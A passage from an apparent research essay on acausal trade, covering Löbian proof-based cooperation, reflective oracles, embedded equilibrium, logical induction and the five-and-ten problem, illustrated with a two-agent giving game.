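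The theorems show that a finite argument can replace an endless series of simulations, but they give less support to the claim that arguments need much less computation. Two ε-grounded copiers with ε = 0.05 need 20 runs on average, while an exhaustive search for proofs takes exponential time. Proof takes less computation than simulation for agents that already know which proof to try.

A reviewer of the post agrees that acausal trade would usually work by abstract reasoning and that literal simulation is mainly a convenient toy model. But the reviewer is "very much unconvinced" that logical proofs are the right mathematical model, because proof search is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the arguments naturally far beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer still expects that superrationality can be justified mathematically in some other way.

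Putting the right proof first answers the objection about search only if someone has already found that proof, so it does little for a trader facing an unfamiliar kind of mind. Cooper and colleagues observe that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program such as a large neural network, which is partly why they turned to simulation.

The objection about toy cases has also held up well. Critch and colleagues extended the result to programs that act at random. Each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 90% when q is 0.95. Payor's lemma extends the result to groups. But all these agents start with a fixed definition of cooperation. *Comparing Payor & Löb* looks for a general decision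 procedure, based on Payor's lemma, that doesn't need such a definition, but does not find one. Traders with many possible exchanges to choose from would need something like it.

### What a trader could prove about an unseen program

A proof about B has to start from some knowledge of B, but it may not need B's whole code. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes a tournament in which programs receive only a description of each other's behaviour in the logic of provability, such as "gives if it can prove that you give". For programs of this type, these descriptions are enough to determine what everyone does. A trader would therefore need to know only under what conditions B gives.

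Critch and colleagues sketch how two human institutions might use a Löb-style argument to cooperate, through a document they call a cooperative affidavit. Each institution first adopts a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Representatives then inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, and attach the records to a signed statement predicting that both will cooperate. Both institutions read the statement, conclude that the other will cooperate, and do so themselves. Critch and colleagues stress that most of the work is in adopting the policies and producing the records. Acausal traders could adopt the policies, but they could never inspect each other, so their knowledge of each other would have to come from somewhere else.

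A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows how much depends on what players can learn by inspecting each other's programs. Suppose each player in a program game can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. Then pure program equilibria can produce only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the giving game, that leaves mutual refusal. The assumption holds in the extreme case where players see nothing of each other's programs.

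This does not rule out acausal trade. The definition of an equilibrium holds B's program fixed while A considers switching, but an evidential decision theorist treats its own switch as evidence about what B has done. Still, the theorem means that proof-searching programs lose their special advantage when neither can observe the other, so any dependence between the traders has to come from what they already have in common.

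A can still prove that if B exists and gives to agents whose giving it can prove, and if B knows that A has the same policy, then both give. The conclusion is only as probable as its assumptions. In the earlier example, where the dependence of 0.324 fell just short of the required 1/3, a proof that made B's prediction certain would raise it to 0.36, which is just enough. The proof would not change the 60% probabilities A assigns to B existing and to B acting on its prediction.

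However, an agent that gives because of a probability of 0.36 is no longer a DupocBot, which requires a proof and refuses here because there is none without B's code. A and B would each have to reason about an agent that acts on probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains why Löb's theorem does not carry over to such agents. Trusting one's belief in x is enough to establish x when beliefs are proofs, but not when they are probabilities, because an agent can be confident that its estimate of x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. The post also warns that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can fail just because two agents use formal systems of different strength, even if each has high confidence in both systems. It suggests that Payor's lemma is more likely to carry over to probabilities.

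## Predictions as fixed points

Proofs give certainty, but traders who know little about each other have to work with probabilities, so another approach to mutual prediction uses them from the start. Agent A looks for a set of predictions, one for each agent, that would remain true if every agent acted on them. Mathematicians call such a set a *fixed point*, because working out how every agent would respond to the predictions gives the same predictions back. A therefore doesn't have to build its prediction of B from B's prediction of A, and so on without end.

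### One condition instead of a chain

Suppose both agents in the giving game follow this rule.

- Threshold agent: give if the other's predicted probability of giving is above 1/2, and refuse if it is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, do either, or choose at random with any odds.

If the prediction is the same for both agents, it is easy to check which values are consistent.

| Predicted probability of giving | What each agent does | Does the prediction remain true? |
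|---|---|---|
| 0 | refuses | yes |
| 0.3 | refuses | no, the true probability is 0 |
| 1/2 | may toss a fair coin | yes, if both do |
| 0.8 | gives | no, the true probability is 1 |
| 1 | gives | yes |

The only fixed points are those where both agents have the same probability of giving, and that probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. If A's probability is anything other than 1/2, B makes a definite choice, and A must then make the same choice.

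This calculation uses no nested models, yet it covers every level of the regress. If both agents give and both predictions are 1, then A is right about B, B is right about A, A is right about what B predicts, and so on to any depth.

The three fixed points are worth different amounts. Each agent gets 2 if both give and 0 if both refuse. If they toss separate coins, all four outcomes are equally likely and each gets 1 on average.

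A simulation that starts from a default answer reaches one of these fixed points without computing the others. If the starting guess is 0.6, both agents would give, so the revised guess is 1 and stays there. A starting guess of 0.4 leads to 0. The default built into a depth-limited copier likewise determines which fixed point it reaches.

Even Contrary, the agent that does the opposite of what a predictor expects, has a fixed point if predictions can be probabilities. Suppose Contrary refuses when its predicted probability of giving is above 1/2, gives when it is below, and may randomize at exactly 1/2. The prediction 1/2 is then correct if Contrary decides by tossing a fair coin. Revising any other guess step by step never reaches 1/2, because the guess jumps between 0 and 1 forever. On a graph of Contrary's probability of giving against the predicted probability, the line drops from 1 to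 0 at 1/2. Randomizing fills in the vertical gap, so the line crosses the diagonal where the two probabilities are equal.

### Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle* supplies a fixed point for all programs at once. It is an idealized device, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced, that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?" M may itself consult the same oracle. If M always finishes and returns 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

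- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Random answers are independent of each other, even when a program repeats a question, so no program can find out in advance what a later one will be.

With such an oracle, the threshold agents become very short programs that return 1 to give. A queries the oracle about whether B returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and gives if the answer is yes. B does the same with A. Each finishes after one query because neither runs the other.

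Contrary asks the oracle whether its own probability of giving is greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Any constant answer would be wrong, because Contrary would never give if the oracle always said yes and would always give if it always said no. The oracle therefore has to answer yes or no with equal probability. Contrary's probability of giving is then exactly 1/2, which is the one case in which the rules permit a random answer. If Contrary asked about 0.3 instead, the oracle would answer yes with probability 0.7, and Contrary would give 30% of the time.

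The oracle gets Contrary's odds exactly right, but it avoids the diagonal argument because nobody who consults it can correctly guess Contrary's actual choice more than half the time.

An agent can also use the oracle to measure another program's probability of giving. Wyeth and colleagues describe a binary search in which each answer halves the range of possible values. With ten questions, the agent can narrow the range to a width of less than 1/1,000 without running the program.

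### Why such an oracle can exist

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one set of oracle answers satisfies the rules. This needed proof because the oracle's answers depend on what programs do, which in turn depends on the oracle's answers.

1. Describe a candidate oracle by two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list holds the probability of a yes to each question. The other holds a value for each program, meant to be the probability that it returns 1.
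2. Revise the list of answers. The probability of a yes becomes 1 if the program's value is above the p in the question, and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, any probability will do.
3. Revise the list of values by looking one step ahead in each program. A program that has stopped gets its output, 1 or 0. A program about to toss a coin gets the average of the values for its two possible next states. A program about to consult the oracle gets a similar average, weighted by the listed probability of a yes.
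4. Because ties leave some freedom, each candidate has a whole set of permitted revisions. This set is never empty, and it contains every mixture of any two of its members. If a series of candidates and their revisions settles down to a limit, the limiting revision is permitted for the limiting candidate.
5. Under these conditions, a general version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some candidate is one of its own permitted revisions. Its two lists agree with each other, so it is a reflective oracle.

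The freedom to randomize at ties is essential. Without it, no candidate could handle Contrary.

The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, but for a limited set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the answers. If there are n questions, and the programs ask only those questions and at most B per run, the game has n(2B + 1) players. The two threshold agents need two questions and ask one each, so their game has six players.

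### Correct predictions without trade

Fallenstein and colleagues designed reflective oracles for agents that follow causal decision theory. Such an agent needs to know which action has the higher expected payoff, given what the other agents' programs will do, and it can find out with one question. It first rescales its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Let u₁ be the expected payoff from giving and u₀ the expected payoff from refusing. The agent describes a program E that returns 1 with probability

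(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and asks whether E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. This is so exactly when giving pays better.

When agents of this kind meet, their choices always form a Nash equilibrium. In the giving game, payoffs run from −1 to 3. Giving lowers A's payoff by 1 point whatever B does. Dividing by the 4-point range makes u₁ − u₀ equal to −1/4, so E returns 1 with probability 3/8. The oracle answers no, and A refuses, as does B for the same reason. Each has predicted the other perfectly without a regress, and each gets 0.

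The agents refuse to give because they are causal decision theorists and hold each other's programs fixed when they compare options. Two threshold agents using the same oracle can both give, but only because reciprocity is built into their rule.

### Beliefs with a grain of truth

An agent has to name the program it asks the oracle about. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who do not know each other's strategies and instead, like Nachbar's, learn by playing a game repeatedly. They proved that such players learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give some positive probability to what the others really do.

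Finding beliefs with this property is the hard part. Suppose each player keeps a list of strategies that the other might be using. A's best response may not be on B's list. If B adds it, B's beliefs change, and so may B's best response, which may now be missing from A's list. If A adds that strategy, A's best response may change again. If this continues, the lists never stop growing and the regress returns. To prevent this, the lists must also be a fixed point, which means each list must already contain the best responses to beliefs about the strategies on the other.

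A narrow list of strategies can include the best responses to the strategies on it. In one of Kalai and Lehrer's examples, every strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates until a set round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. If A thinks B will very probably stop cooperating in round 10, A may do best to stop in round 9, and that strategy is also on the list. But the list covers a single game and leaves out nearly everything else a player might do. Impossibility results by Nachbar and by Foster and Young made it seem unlikely that a much larger list could have the same property.

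Wyeth and colleagues found one by fixing a reflective oracle and taking every strategy that a program can carry out with its help. This includes all the strategies that ordinary programs can carry out. To show that the list contains what it needs to, they prove two things:

- A player can spread its belief over the whole list, because it is possible to number the programs and give each some weight. A program with the oracle can produce predictions that take every strategy on the list seriously, so these combined predictions are themselves on the list.
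- A best response to these predictions is on the list as well. Here the oracle does something that extra precision could not. If two actions are worth exactly the same, a player could calculate their values to ever more decimal places and never learn that they are equal, whereas one question to the oracle always produces a choice.

Each player therefore gives positive probability to what the others do. In a repeated game with known rules, play gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to games whose rules the players have to discover, provided the players use Thompson sampling. In this method, a player draws a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. By Wyeth and colleagues' count, it took 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper for anyone to find a class of strategies large enough to be interesting.

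Any grain of truth is enough for a player with unlimited rounds ahead, because a belief that starts at one in a billion can grow to near certainty as evidence arrives. An acausal trader gets no such evidence, so its starting beliefs must already be nearly right. A one-in-a-billion chance that B reciprocates is too small to bring the dependence above 1/3.

### An answer without a deadline

No program can be a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges on the right answer. Formally, a function f is limit-computable if there is a program φ such that φ(x, k) approaches f(x) as k grows. Wyeth and colleagues describe this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision". They contrast it with the stronger property of being *estimable*, which means that a program can approximate the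 function to any precision chosen in advance.

The halting problem, for example, is limit-computable even though no program can solve it. A procedure can run the program in question, start with the guess "runs forever", and change the guess to "stops" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once and is right in the end. But while the program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether the current guess is final.

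A trader that approximates a reflective oracle is in the same position. After 10³⁰ operations it has a guess about whether B gives. That guess may be final or may change in the next hour, and the trader can't tell which from the calculation. With more computing power it can get further through the series of guesses, but no general formula gives the point at which it can safely stop. Two traders who stop at different points may also hold incompatible guesses, even if both series would eventually have led to the same fixed point.

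### Separated agents need the same fixed point

Many reflective oracles exist. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads best-responding agents to play it. The threshold agents' three fixed points also belong to different oracles.

An oracle's guarantee covers only programs that consult that same oracle. Suppose A consults an oracle that predicts both threshold agents will give, and B consults one that predicts both will refuse. A gives and B refuses, so A gets −1 and B gets 3. Neither oracle is faulty, because each correctly predicts what the agents would do if both consulted it.

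Ignoring the coin-tossing fixed point, let s be the probability that B settles on the same fixed point as A, whichever one A settles on. The calculation is then the same as for a predictor with accuracy s, so giving is better for A only if s is above 2/3.

Wyeth and colleagues assume that the players share an oracle, which picks out a fixed point that all of them know. They say their result makes Nash equilibria natural to the extent that supplying a common oracle is natural. The designer of a computer network could supply one, but separated traders have no common designer. Any procedure for approximating an oracle converges on only one oracle, so agents who chose the same procedure would eventually share a fixed point, but they would have to choose the procedure without consulting each other.

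A rule such as "use the fixed point that is best for everyone" would select mutual giving for the threshold agents. It does not select a fixed point when A prefers one exchange and B another. Even when it does, A needs some reason to think that B follows the rule.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Agents that hold each other's programs fixed will refuse to give in the giving game, however good their predictions are. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) construct agents that compare their options differently. The usual idealized learner has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate from that environment. These agents instead have beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which includes both the agent and its environment. They predict their own actions as well as their observations, and learn from both.

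A small example, adapted from the paper, shows what this changes. Suppose A thinks it lives in one of two equally likely universes, one generous and one selfish. A and B each give with probability 0.9 in the generous universe and 0.1 in the selfish one. Their choices are independent within each universe.

If A gives, the probability that it is in the generous universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and B's probability of giving becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If A refuses, the same calculation yields 0.18. The dependence is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, well above 1/3. A expects 1.46 from giving and 0.54 from refusing, so it gives. A learner whose beliefs leave out its own policy would put B's probability of giving at 0.5 either way, so it would refuse.

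These agents follow evidential decision theory. A treats B's choice as dependent on its own because it is uncertain what kind of agents the two of them are. The choices have no causal link, and A does not believe that they have one.

That uncertainty is also a weakness. If A is already 99% sure that it lives in the generous universe, it learns almost nothing from giving. B's probability of giving is then about 0.90 if A gives and 0.83 if A refuses. The dependence is only about 0.07, so A refuses, even though it believes that agents like it hardly ever refuse. Neal's embezzlers had the same difficulty, since the more they knew about their kind, the less they learned from their own choices.

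For such agents to predict each other consistently, their beliefs need a grain of truth about universes that contain agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues obtain this either with reflective oracles or with a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*, which predicts what comes next in a universe whose programs may query the device's own predictions. They prove that such inductors exist, but not that there is only one for a given set of starting beliefs, so different inductors could lead agents to different fixed points. An inductor is also tied to one set of starting beliefs, while agents with different starting beliefs can share a reflective oracle.

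### Embedded equilibrium

Suppose agent A is certain that it will give. To evaluate refusing, A needs the probability that B gives if A refuses. But A assigns zero probability to refusing, so the rules of probability don't determine that value.

Meulemans and colleagues fill this gap with a *dependency distribution*, q, which every agent knows. It assigns probabilities to the combinations of policies that the agents could have, given how the agents are related. If they are copies of each other, for instance, q gives no probability to combinations in which their choices differ. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response when the agent judges its options as follows:

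- For a choice that it sometimes makes, it uses what the others really do.
- For a choice that it never makes, it uses q.

The agents' real policies must also be one of the combinations that q allows. The idea draws on the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium.

Suppose both agents give in the giving game, so A gets 2. A expects 3h from refusing, where h is the probability under q that B gives if A refuses. Mutual giving is therefore an embedded equilibrium if h is at most 2/3. This condition holds for exact copies, for which h is 0, but fails if B would give regardless, because h is then 1.

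Suppose instead that both agents refuse, so A gets 0. Let g be the probability under q that B gives if A gives. A expects 3g − 1 from giving, so mutual refusal is an embedded equilibrium if g is at most 1/3. If the agents are exact copies, g is 1, so mutual refusal is not an embedded equilibrium.

For agents who are less alike, mutual giving and mutual refusal can both be embedded equilibria. For example, if q puts B's probability of giving at 30% whatever A does, then h is below 2/3 and g is below 1/3, so both outcomes qualify. Mutual giving qualifies even though q treats B's choice as independent of A's, because A judges giving by what B really does and refusing by q. Under this definition, cooperation can be stable, but agents may not reach it, and the problem of choosing between fixed points remains.

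Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium for a q in which the others' policies stay the same whatever A does. Whether a trade is an equilibrium therefore depends on q, which Meulemans and colleagues take as given. They suggest that nature might set q, as it does for genetic relatives, or that a designer might, as when a program plays against itself.

### When such agents end up giving

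Meulemans and colleagues work through a case in which two identical agents don't know that they are identical. The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, see each other's moves and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and believes that otherwise the other's policy is drawn independently from the same pool of possible policies as its own.

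Because the agents are in fact identical, they make the same move in every round, which gradually convinces them that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have made all the moves so far. The dependence is then the current probability that the other agent is a copy:

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

In a repeated giving game with α = 0.1, for example, half of the policies in the pool might refuse in the first round, a quarter in the first two, and an eighth in the first three. The dependence starts at 0.1, so both agents refuse. It rises to 0.18 after one round of mutual refusal, 0.31 after two, and 0.47 after three. Since 0.47 is above 1/3, both agents give from the fourth round on. If α is too small, or if too many policies in the pool always refuse, the dependence never reaches 1/3 and both agents refuse forever.

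An acausal trader chooses before it has seen any moves, when m is 1 and the dependence is α. It gives only if it thinks from the outset that B has more than a one in three chance of being a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because simpler hypotheses should get more weight. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that the Solomonoff prior, a standard way of favouring simple hypotheses, always links an agent's own policy to its surroundings to some extent.

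This supports taking copies seriously, but it doesn't show that α exceeds 1/3. The comparison is between a copy and one particular stranger, and there are many possible strangers. If an agent's program takes n bits to write down, a universe containing a specific different program of that length needs about n more bits, which lowers its weight by a factor of about 2ⁿ. But there are about 2ⁿ programs of that length, so together the strangers can weigh about as much as the copy. Whether the copy or the strangers weigh more depends on the language used to describe universes, and two separated agents may not use the same one.

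The general theorems also depend on whether the agents start with the same beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach an embedded equilibrium in repeated games if they share the same starting beliefs and those beliefs contain a grain of truth. If their starting beliefs differ, the agents are only guaranteed to approach a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them.

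Outside games in which everyone sees every move and knows the payoffs, this weaker condition excludes very little, because any definite policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For example, an agent convinced that any change in its behaviour would bring disaster may never change, and so never find out that it was wrong. Acausal traders never observe each other, so a trader that always refuses because it expects no gift in return can keep its belief, and so can one that always gives because it expects a gift.

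## Reasoning with unfinished computations

If a DupocBot runs out of time before it can prove that its counterpart will give, it refuses, even if everything it has worked out so far suggests that the counterpart will. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may do better by estimating how likely the program is to give and revising that estimate as it searches for a proof.

### Betting on a distant digit

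*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise. The only guidance from standard decision theory is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which is probably beyond any computer. A sensible bettor takes the 0.6, because distant digits of π seem to be 1 about half the time.

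The bettor's doubt about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about something that follows from what one knows but has not yet been computed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, contrast it with empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing how an unseen coin landed, which no amount of thinking can resolve.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Its laws require that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Every true statement about the digits of π follows from the basic facts of arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

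B's choice in the giving game is like the digit. Suppose A has B's code, which takes 10⁴⁰ steps to reach a decision, and A can carry out only 10³⁰. The code already determines whether B gives, but A has to choose before it can find out. A real trader would also be empirically uncertain, because it wouldn't know which code B has. If A thought B was equally likely to be running either of two programs, and estimated a 0.9 probability that the first gives and 0.3 that the second does, its overall estimate would be 0.6.

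### A market in logical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues' method for assigning such probabilities, *logical induction*, works like a stock market. Every sentence in a formal language has a share. A share in "B gives" is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. Prices change once a day, while a slow process of deduction proves theorems that gradually settle what the shares are worth.

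The participants in the market are programs, which we can call speculators to distinguish them from A and B. On day n, a speculator reads the prices so far and places its orders. Its running time may grow no faster than some polynomial in n. A speculator *exploits* the market if its profits can grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents forever, a speculator could buy one share a day and, once the theorem was published, make 50 cents on every share. A *logical inductor* is any series of prices that no speculator can exploit.

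Speculators can correct prices without knowing anything about which choice B will make. Suppose a share in "B gives" costs 30 cents, a share in "B refuses" costs 50 cents, and exactly one of the two sentences is provable. A speculator that buys one of each spends 80 cents and is sure to get $1 back. An inductor can't keep offering a sure profit like this, so the prices of such pairs must approach a total of $1.

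Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an ordinary program can compute suitable prices, whereas no program can be a reflective oracle. Their algorithm lists all the efficient speculators, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one. Every day it looks for prices at which this combined speculator could make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the rules require orders to change smoothly as prices change. For example, a speculator that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

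This also works for Contrary. Suppose the nth in a series of Contraries gives if and only if the market prices its giving below 50 cents on day n. The prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient speculator can tell which side they will fall on.

### Guarantees without a deadline

Market prices can reflect a pattern long before deduction confirms it. Suppose a simple procedure can write out an endless list of programs, B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, all of which eventually give. Running the nth program may take far longer than n days. Even so, the price of "Bₙ gives" on day n approaches $1 as n grows, because otherwise a speculator could keep buying the cheap shares and waiting for them to pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the way the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones. If instead 70%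 of the programs give, and no efficient method can pick out a group that gives more or less often, the price approaches 70 cents.

But a trader has to choose on a particular day, and the criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. An inductor could therefore price "B gives" at 99 cents for the first billion days, whatever B does.

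There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. A second program could then determine whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price after the computed day for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence were unprovable, one of these checks would eventually find the price outside the margin. No program can determine provability in every case, so the first program cannot exist.

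*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also notes that the theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The algorithm is very inefficient, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use. It also has no way to focus on one question, so A could not direct it to spend its 10³⁰ operations on B.

### Beliefs about beliefs

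A more traditional approach would be for A to assign a probability to everything B might believe, including B's possible beliefs about A's beliefs. This quickly becomes intractable, even in poker. Whether a large bet is a bluff depends on how the bettor expects the other player to react, which depends on how the bettor thinks the other player will interpret the bet, and so on. The regress may be finite, since there are finitely many hands and the game ends. But a fully Bayesian player would still need more computation than the physical universe could provide, even if the players knew each other's algorithms.

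The same growth appears in a tiny version of the giving game. Suppose giving reduces each agent's payoff by either a little or a lot, only that agent knows which, and all probabilities are multiples of one tenth.

| Level | What A's belief is about | Number of possible beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B's cost | 11 |
| 2 | B's cost and B's level 1 belief | 44,352,165 |
| 3 | B's cost and B's level 2 belief | about 10⁷³ |

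At level 2 there are 22 combinations of a cost and a belief, and 44,352,165 ways to divide probability among them in steps of one tenth. With 10³⁰ operations, A could not even list the beliefs at level 3.

Agents can avoid working through such a list by looking for predictions that are consistent from the start, as strong poker programs do when they approximate an equilibrium. For some problems, a compact formula generates the endless series of nested beliefs. An agent can also use a simpler model of its counterpart and accept less accuracy. If A models B only as "gives 70% of the time", A can compute with the model easily, but it leaves out whether B's choice depends on A's, which is what a trader most needs to know.

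A logical inductor also simplifies when it predicts B. The probability it assigns to "B gives" depends on the patterns its traders have found, which may or may not involve B's beliefs about A.

### When two such reasoners meet

The forum post *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers logical inductors that play the same game repeatedly and sometimes try an action they would not normally choose. Its main result concerns *correlated equilibria*, which are patterns of joint play in which no player, knowing its own move, would expect to gain by switching to another. In the game of Chicken, for instance, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to go straight while the other swerves. Taking turns going straight is a correlated equilibrium. The post sketches how two inductors might come to do this if one happens to start with a bias towards going straight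 on even days and the other on odd days. Each learns to swerve on the other's days, and they keep taking turns after the biases are gone.

The proof requires the inductors to be about equally powerful. The post's counterexample is a version of matching pennies in which the weaker player wins if the coins differ and gets a tiny consolation prize if both show heads. The stronger player can work out what the weaker one will normally do, so the weaker player settles for showing heads to collect the consolation prize. The result is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium.

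The proof also assumes that the dependence is zero in the long run, meaning that neither inductor treats its own move as evidence about the other's. The only correlated equilibrium of the giving game is mutual refusal, so inductors that satisfy this assumption learn to predict each other and both refuse. A commenter asked whether anyone had proved that the assumption holds in an interesting case, such as perfectly symmetric players. The assumption fails for exact copies whose moves always match, because each copy's move is perfect evidence about the other's.

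Most other convergence results also suggest that agents won't trade. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that agents who learn to predict each other's next move, and choose the best response to it, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the single round, so they would refuse to give in the giving game. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves convergence to approximate Nash equilibria for agents whose play becomes optimal in the long run, but gives an example where Bayesian agents who don't know the rules of matching pennies never converge. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, as Meulemans and colleagues restate it, requires players to see every move.

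One result does leave room for trade. Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that face a long series of decisions and see what each choice earns. An agent has a set of hypotheses, each of which names an action and the reward to expect from it. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

- Its own estimates of its rewards must not be too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps forecasting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the forecasts.

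The agents try to do well only in the current round, so the threat of later retaliation doesn't affect their choices. Two of them can still settle into any pattern of play, including a coordinated one, that gives each at least as much as it could guarantee itself regardless of what the other did. In the giving game, mutual giving and mutual refusal both meet this condition.

Under the testing condition, A has to keep testing the hypothesis "refuse, and expect 2.5", because its forecast is higher than the 2 that A gets from mutual giving. A earns 3 in the test rounds if B gives, and so can't reject the hypothesis, but earns 0 and can reject it if B refuses in those rounds. The same applies to any forecast above 2, so mutual giving lasts only if B refuses in at least a third of the rounds in which A tests refusing, which keeps A's average in those rounds at 2 or less. Two copies of one program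 that run their tests at the same moments meet this requirement automatically, but two strangers would need some other reason for their tests to coincide.

### The five-and-ten problem

A estimates the dependence by comparing two probabilities. One of them concerns an action that A won't take, and A may know that it won't.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that this can go badly wrong even without a counterpart. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5,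 and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in formal logic a false statement implies anything.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The proof system can establish this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P.
4. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

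DIMCID, the program that refuses everyone, has the same flaw. Acting on the shortest proof about what each action leads to avoids the flaw in the case of the two bills, where the honest proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that as the agent's surroundings become harder to predict, the honest proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly does. That is a problem for trade, because a counterpart is about as hard to predict as anything could be.

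If A reasons with probabilities instead of proofs and is certain that it will refuse, the probability that B gives if A gives is 0/0, which is undefined. A dependency distribution is meant to fill this gap.

If an agent is slightly unsure what it will do, the fraction is well defined but may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to go badly because it would have to be malfunctioning to take it. If that expectation is the only reason it keeps going left, it may be missing a better path.

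A trader could make the same mistake. Suppose A is 99.9% sure it will refuse, and thinks B gives with probability 0.05 if A refuses. A might still give, because of a hardware fault or because it finds an unexpected argument for giving. A would learn nothing about B from a fault. But if A found such an argument, B would probably find it too, and would then give with probability 0.95.

| Share of the unlikely cases that are faults | Probability that B gives if A gives | Dependence |
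|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The threshold is 1/3, so the first agent refuses and the second gives. The decision depends entirely on the ratio between two probabilities, both below one in a thousand. An agent that always refuses gets no experience that would correct those probabilities.

If A's code makes it refuse, then asking what B would do if A gave is asking about a logical impossibility. Mathematicians seem able to answer such questions. For example, before Fermat's last theorem was proved, they could sensibly say what would follow if it were false. Garrabrant and colleagues list this ability among those a good reasoner should have, but leave open how far logical inductors have it.

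### Trying the other action on purpose

An agent that faces similar decisions many times can force itself to choose each action occasionally. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that whenever an agent becomes too confident of what it will choose, it should choose something else. An agent following this rule would sometimes take the $10 and learn that it gets $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will experiment, or it could treat the experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary decisions.

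Forced exploration works less well when someone else is predicting the agent. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, and the agent profits from it. The agent could conclude that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer would never have hired an agent that stole as a matter of policy.

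In a repeated giving game, suppose B correctly predicts and copies A's usual behaviour but can't foresee A's random experiments. If A usually refuses, B refuses too, and A loses 1 whenever it experiments with giving. If A usually gives, B gives too, and A gets 3 instead of 2 whenever it experiments with refusing. Either way, A finds from its experiments that refusing is 1 point better, just as it would if B ignored A entirely. But A would raise its payoff from 0 to 2 if it switched from usually refusing to usually giving. A can't discover this gain through its experiments because B's choice depends on A's usual behaviour, which the experiments don't change.

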